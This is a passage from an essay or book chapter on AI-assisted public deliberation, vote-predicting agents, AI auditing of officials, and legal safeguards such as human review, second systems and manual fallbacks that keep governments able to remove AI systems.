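3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the best drafts.
5. Members rank these and criticise the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and members vote again.

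The rule for counting votes can change which statement wins. Suppose three members of a group of five rank three statements A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them C, B, A. The Habermas Machine's method picks A, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. A rule that protects the least satisfied member would pick B, which nobody ranks last. An earlier version of the system tried both kinds of rule, and a participant who saw only the winning statement could not tell which one the builders had used.

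The 2023 trials involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Harvard School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, and that disagreement fell in groups that used the AI but not in groups that talked without a mediator. The preference was narrow, but the AI took seconds while the human mediators took minutes. After the round of criticism, the AI's statements gave minority views more weight than was proportional to their numbers.

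In the last stage, a representative sample of the public discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that this virtual assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony of a real one. The researchers also set the questions, so a group asked whether the state should provide free childcare from birth will not produce a statement that the money should go to care for the elderly.

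In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations between charities. When an AI led the five-minute chat, groups came no closer to agreement, but people preferred having it there. The AI also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants felt more included, although measures of participation showed no improvement, and they reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI influenced the result. These chats were much shorter than the Habermas Machine's rounds, and the AI took part in them instead of drafting a text. Still, the results show that people's satisfaction is poor evidence that they kept control.

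Critics also object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the argument that Habermas himself never thought debate should aim at it. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* criticises the design for reducing people to producing and rating opinions in private. Talking to each other may matter, since *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that organised discussions among citizens had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while one-to-one conversations with AI models did not.

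Checking an AI's statement against people's opinions becomes harder as groups grow. Five people can read each other's opinions in about two minutes. A thousand opinions of 100 words each would take nearly seven hours to read, so almost nobody could tell whether the AI had invented or dropped a view. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting the thousand people into 100 tables of ten, combining the tables' statements ten at a time, and then combining the results. Each person could check their own table's statement in about four minutes. A false statement from another table would still be included unless someone at that table noticed it.

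The London borough of Camden has tried a larger process on a real policy, care for adults who need support. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 residents took part between September 2025 and March 2026. The council credits the turnout to community groups and active outreach more than to technology. Thousands of comments were grouped into ten themes, which a panel of 41 residents discussed online. The panel proposed 142 actions, which the project team cut to 71 by merging duplicates. Thirty panel members returned to vote on a final list of expectations, and each expectation won between 83 and 97 per cent support, according to Camden Council's impact report. That is 25 to 29 people if all 30 voted.

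In part of the panel's discussion, software replaced the human facilitator and nudged people who had not spoken. In *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, Demos, the think tank that ran the trial, describes long silences at first, though at least 83 per cent of participants felt they had chances to contribute. The council still prefers to meet residents in person or to combine in-person and online discussion.

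The council kept the decision. The report to its cabinet recommended that members "note" the residents' expectations, which commits them to very little. People can easily lose interest if they give their views and nothing changes. Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, expects AI to extend structured discussion from dozens of people to tens of thousands, but thinks democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern it.

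### Agents that vote for a citizen

For César Hidalgo's idea of a software agent for each citizen to work, the agent must know its owner's views well enough to rank proposals or vote. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested how well language models could predict people's policy choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from a list of 67, taken from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained the models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning.

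The best model correctly predicted which of two proposals a person would choose 77 per cent of the time, and three others did so about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the models also did better than assuming that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. These models are old and were not given the person's earlier choices. An agent with that information would probably predict better.

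All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without. Such differences can change the result of a vote. Suppose 52 per cent of citizens oppose a new tax and 48 per cent support it, and the agents vote correctly for 65 per cent of the opponents and 80 per cent of the supporters. The tax then gets 56.6 per cent of the agents' votes and passes against the majority's wishes. If the agents voted correctly for 77 per cent of each group, the opponents would win narrowly.

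Gudiño and colleagues also found that some predictions changed when the two options swapped places, in some cases more than 30 per cent of the time. Whoever chose the order of the options could therefore change the result. The researchers concluded that the models were not ready for use in a full system of this kind.

The agents were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with everyone. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75 per cent. A council could use such an estimate like a poll, without letting any agent vote.

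*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, launched since then, that shows how people behave once they have an AI agent. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals it joins open debates on topics where its notes seem sufficient, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. The software combines the rankings and picks the winning statement. The user can correct anything, and a weekly email points out the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them.

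Eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view was showing through instead of the user's. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled each other more than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, and in one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Corrections changed only what the agent did next and left its similar past contributions in place.

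If ten million people delegated their votes to agents built on one model, the company behind it could have more influence than any party, because a small change in training could move many votes in the same direction. It would help if citizens chose between competing models. Fairer ways of counting votes may help too. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from the Swiss city of Aarau and elsewhere that such methods reduce the effect of biases in AI voting aids.

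An agent could also choose which proposals its user reads and leave the voting to the user. Spending ten minutes on each of 100 proposals a year would take a citizen almost 17 hours. If the agent picked the ten it was least sure about and left the user's vote blank on the rest, the user would need less than two hours. Turnout on most proposals would be low, but every vote would come from a person.

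Gudiño-Rosero has since extended the idea from citizens to parties. The thesis uses the legislative records of Swiss members of parliament to build an agent for each, and lets agents from the same party debate. The aim is to test whether the result covers more of the party's internal disagreements than its official statements do. Party members could use such a tool to challenge their leaders, who would still decide the party's position.

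### Auditing officials without deciding for them

AI can also audit decisions after officials make them. The software reads every decision, and human investigators look into the ones it flags. Brazil's federal auditors already use a program called Alice that reads new tenders and alerts them to suspicious ones.

Suppose a country signs 100,000 contracts a year, and 1,000 of them are corrupt. The software flags 900 of the corrupt contracts and 4,950, or 5 per cent, of the honest ones. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged contracts are corrupt, so nobody should lose a job because of a flag. But investigators with time to check 1,000 contracts would find about 150 corrupt ones if they chose from the flagged contracts, and about ten if they chose at random.

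This design probably gives up the least control, because investigators need evidence that would convince a court. But someone decides which 1,000 of the 5,850 flags to pursue. If the head of the audit office owes the job to a minister, flags on the minister's friends may wait for years. Publishing how many flags the office received from each ministry, and what happened to them, would make this harder to hide.

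An AI auditor can also become the decision-maker by accident. Suppose software scores every housing application and flags each official who departs from its score. Officials soon learn to follow the score to avoid being investigated, and the software ends up allocating the housing. To avoid this, the software should look for signs of wrongdoing, such as payments to relatives, and investigators should examine equal numbers of cases where the official agreed and disagreed with it.

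### Limits that keep people in charge

Governments can also limit AI by law, most simply by reserving some offices and decisions for people. Election rules already require candidates to be people, which is why Gaitana's makers had to put forward human proxies. Germany's administrative procedure law allows a fully automatic decision only where another law permits it and the case leaves the official no discretion. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council barred the state from basing a decision about a person solely on software that can rewrite its own rules without the responsible office's control.

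Decisions reserved for people are slower and sometimes worse. If the New York bail simulation is right, judges jail many people whom an algorithm could safely release. Requiring a human decision also achieves little if the official has 72 seconds per case.

A named person should be answerable for each decision. Albania's constitutional court has held that the official who holds a power remains responsible when using technology. The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automatic decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a computed credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so having a person sign off at the end may not be enough. The EU's AI Act also requires trained people with real authority to oversee high-risk systems, but those duties do not apply yet.

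Abiri adds that the public should be able to see a system's rules and a log of every change to them. People should also get short letters explaining serious decisions, and a review by a person within a published time limit. A successful challenge should correct the rule as well as the individual result, which would have mattered in Australia's Robodebt scheme. An office that decides 40,000 cases a day would need 25 reviewers if one applicant in 100 asked for a review and each review took half an hour.

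In the United States, such protections depend partly on the president. A 2024 White House memorandum required agencies to offer human review and remedies for AI uses that affect people's rights. The next administration replaced it in 2025 with one that still calls for human oversight and appeals in "high-impact" uses. A later president could drop both protections without asking Congress.

Governments could also give each AI system's authority an expiry date, so that it lapses unless parliament votes to renew it. Legislatures often do this with emergency and surveillance powers, though rarely with software. In March 2020 the US Congress let lapse a part of the Patriot Act that allowed the FBI to demand business records in terrorism cases. Renewals take up parliament's time, and a deadline makes officials reluctant to invest in a system that may disappear. Parliament also can't realistically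 let the authority lapse if the office can't work without the system.

A government can buy two systems from different companies and use each to check the other. In the table, an office decides 40,000 yes-or-no cases a day, each system gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and a person correctly settles every case where the two disagree.

| Arrangement | Cases a person must settle each day | Wrong decisions that get through |
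|---|---|---|
| One system | 0 | 2,000 |
| Two systems with unrelated errors | 3,800 | 100 |
| Two systems that share a fifth of their errors | 3,200 | 400 |

At ten minutes each, 3,800 cases would keep 79 officials busy. An office with 100 people signing drafts could do this with its existing staff, who would spend their time on the doubtful cases. The office would need a second contract, and almost a tenth of applicants would wait longer for an answer. Under US purchasing guidance, agencies should avoid depending on one AI supplier, but they are not required to have a second system.

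The remaining limit is a fallback that works without AI. An office could decide one case in 20 by hand, without seeing the software's answer. With 40,000 cases a day, this would take about 42 full-time officials. They would keep their skills, and comparing their decisions with the software's would show how often the two disagree. If the system failed, the office would still need hundreds more people, but these officials could train them and handle the most urgent cases first. EU law already requires banks to test their continuity plans and to prepare for leaving a critical technology supplier, but few ministries face an equally strict rule for AI.

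Germany's experience with voting machines shows the value of a fallback. About two million voters lived in areas that used the machines in the 2005 election. In March 2009 the constitutional court ruled that their use had been unconstitutional, because ordinary citizens could not check the count without technical knowledge. The country voted on paper that September, an easy change because most of Germany had never stopped using paper.

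### Could voters remove the system within one term?

We can test all these limits by asking whether someone elected on a promise to remove an AI system could remove and replace it before the next election. If the work takes longer than a term, voters can't judge whether that person kept the promise, and the next winner can also say there wasn't enough time.

A mayor with a four-year term could ask an AI system each morning what to do and follow its advice. City staff would still write the budget and decide on permits. If voters chose someone else, the advice would stop on the day the new mayor took office. Voters could probably have ended Victor Miller's plan to follow a chatbot as mayor of Cheyenne in the same way, although OpenAI could have removed the chatbot sooner.

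Now suppose the AI advises the mayor to save money by letting it handle the budget and permits too, and the mayor agrees. Four years later, a challenger wins by promising to end the arrangement. The city needs 12 months to choose a replacement through a public tender, three to move the records, and nine to run the old and new systems side by side. The new mayor finishes in 24 months, halfway through the term. But if the old supplier keeps the records in a form no other system can read, and the city needs 30 months to rebuild them, the switch takes 51 months and ends three months after the next election.

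The city could find out in advance which of these situations it is in. It could switch the system off for a week every year, and have staff copy the records to another system and check that they open. Voters would also need to know what the AI had advised, because they can't remove a system they have never heard of. Removing it would not undo every decision made on its advice. If the mayor sold the waterworks because the AI recommended it, the next mayor could not simply take them back.

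How closely the mayor follows the AI hardly affects the result of the test. A mayor who has never promised to follow an AI still fails if the city's budget, permits and payroll all run on one company's system and nobody on the staff can do the work without it.
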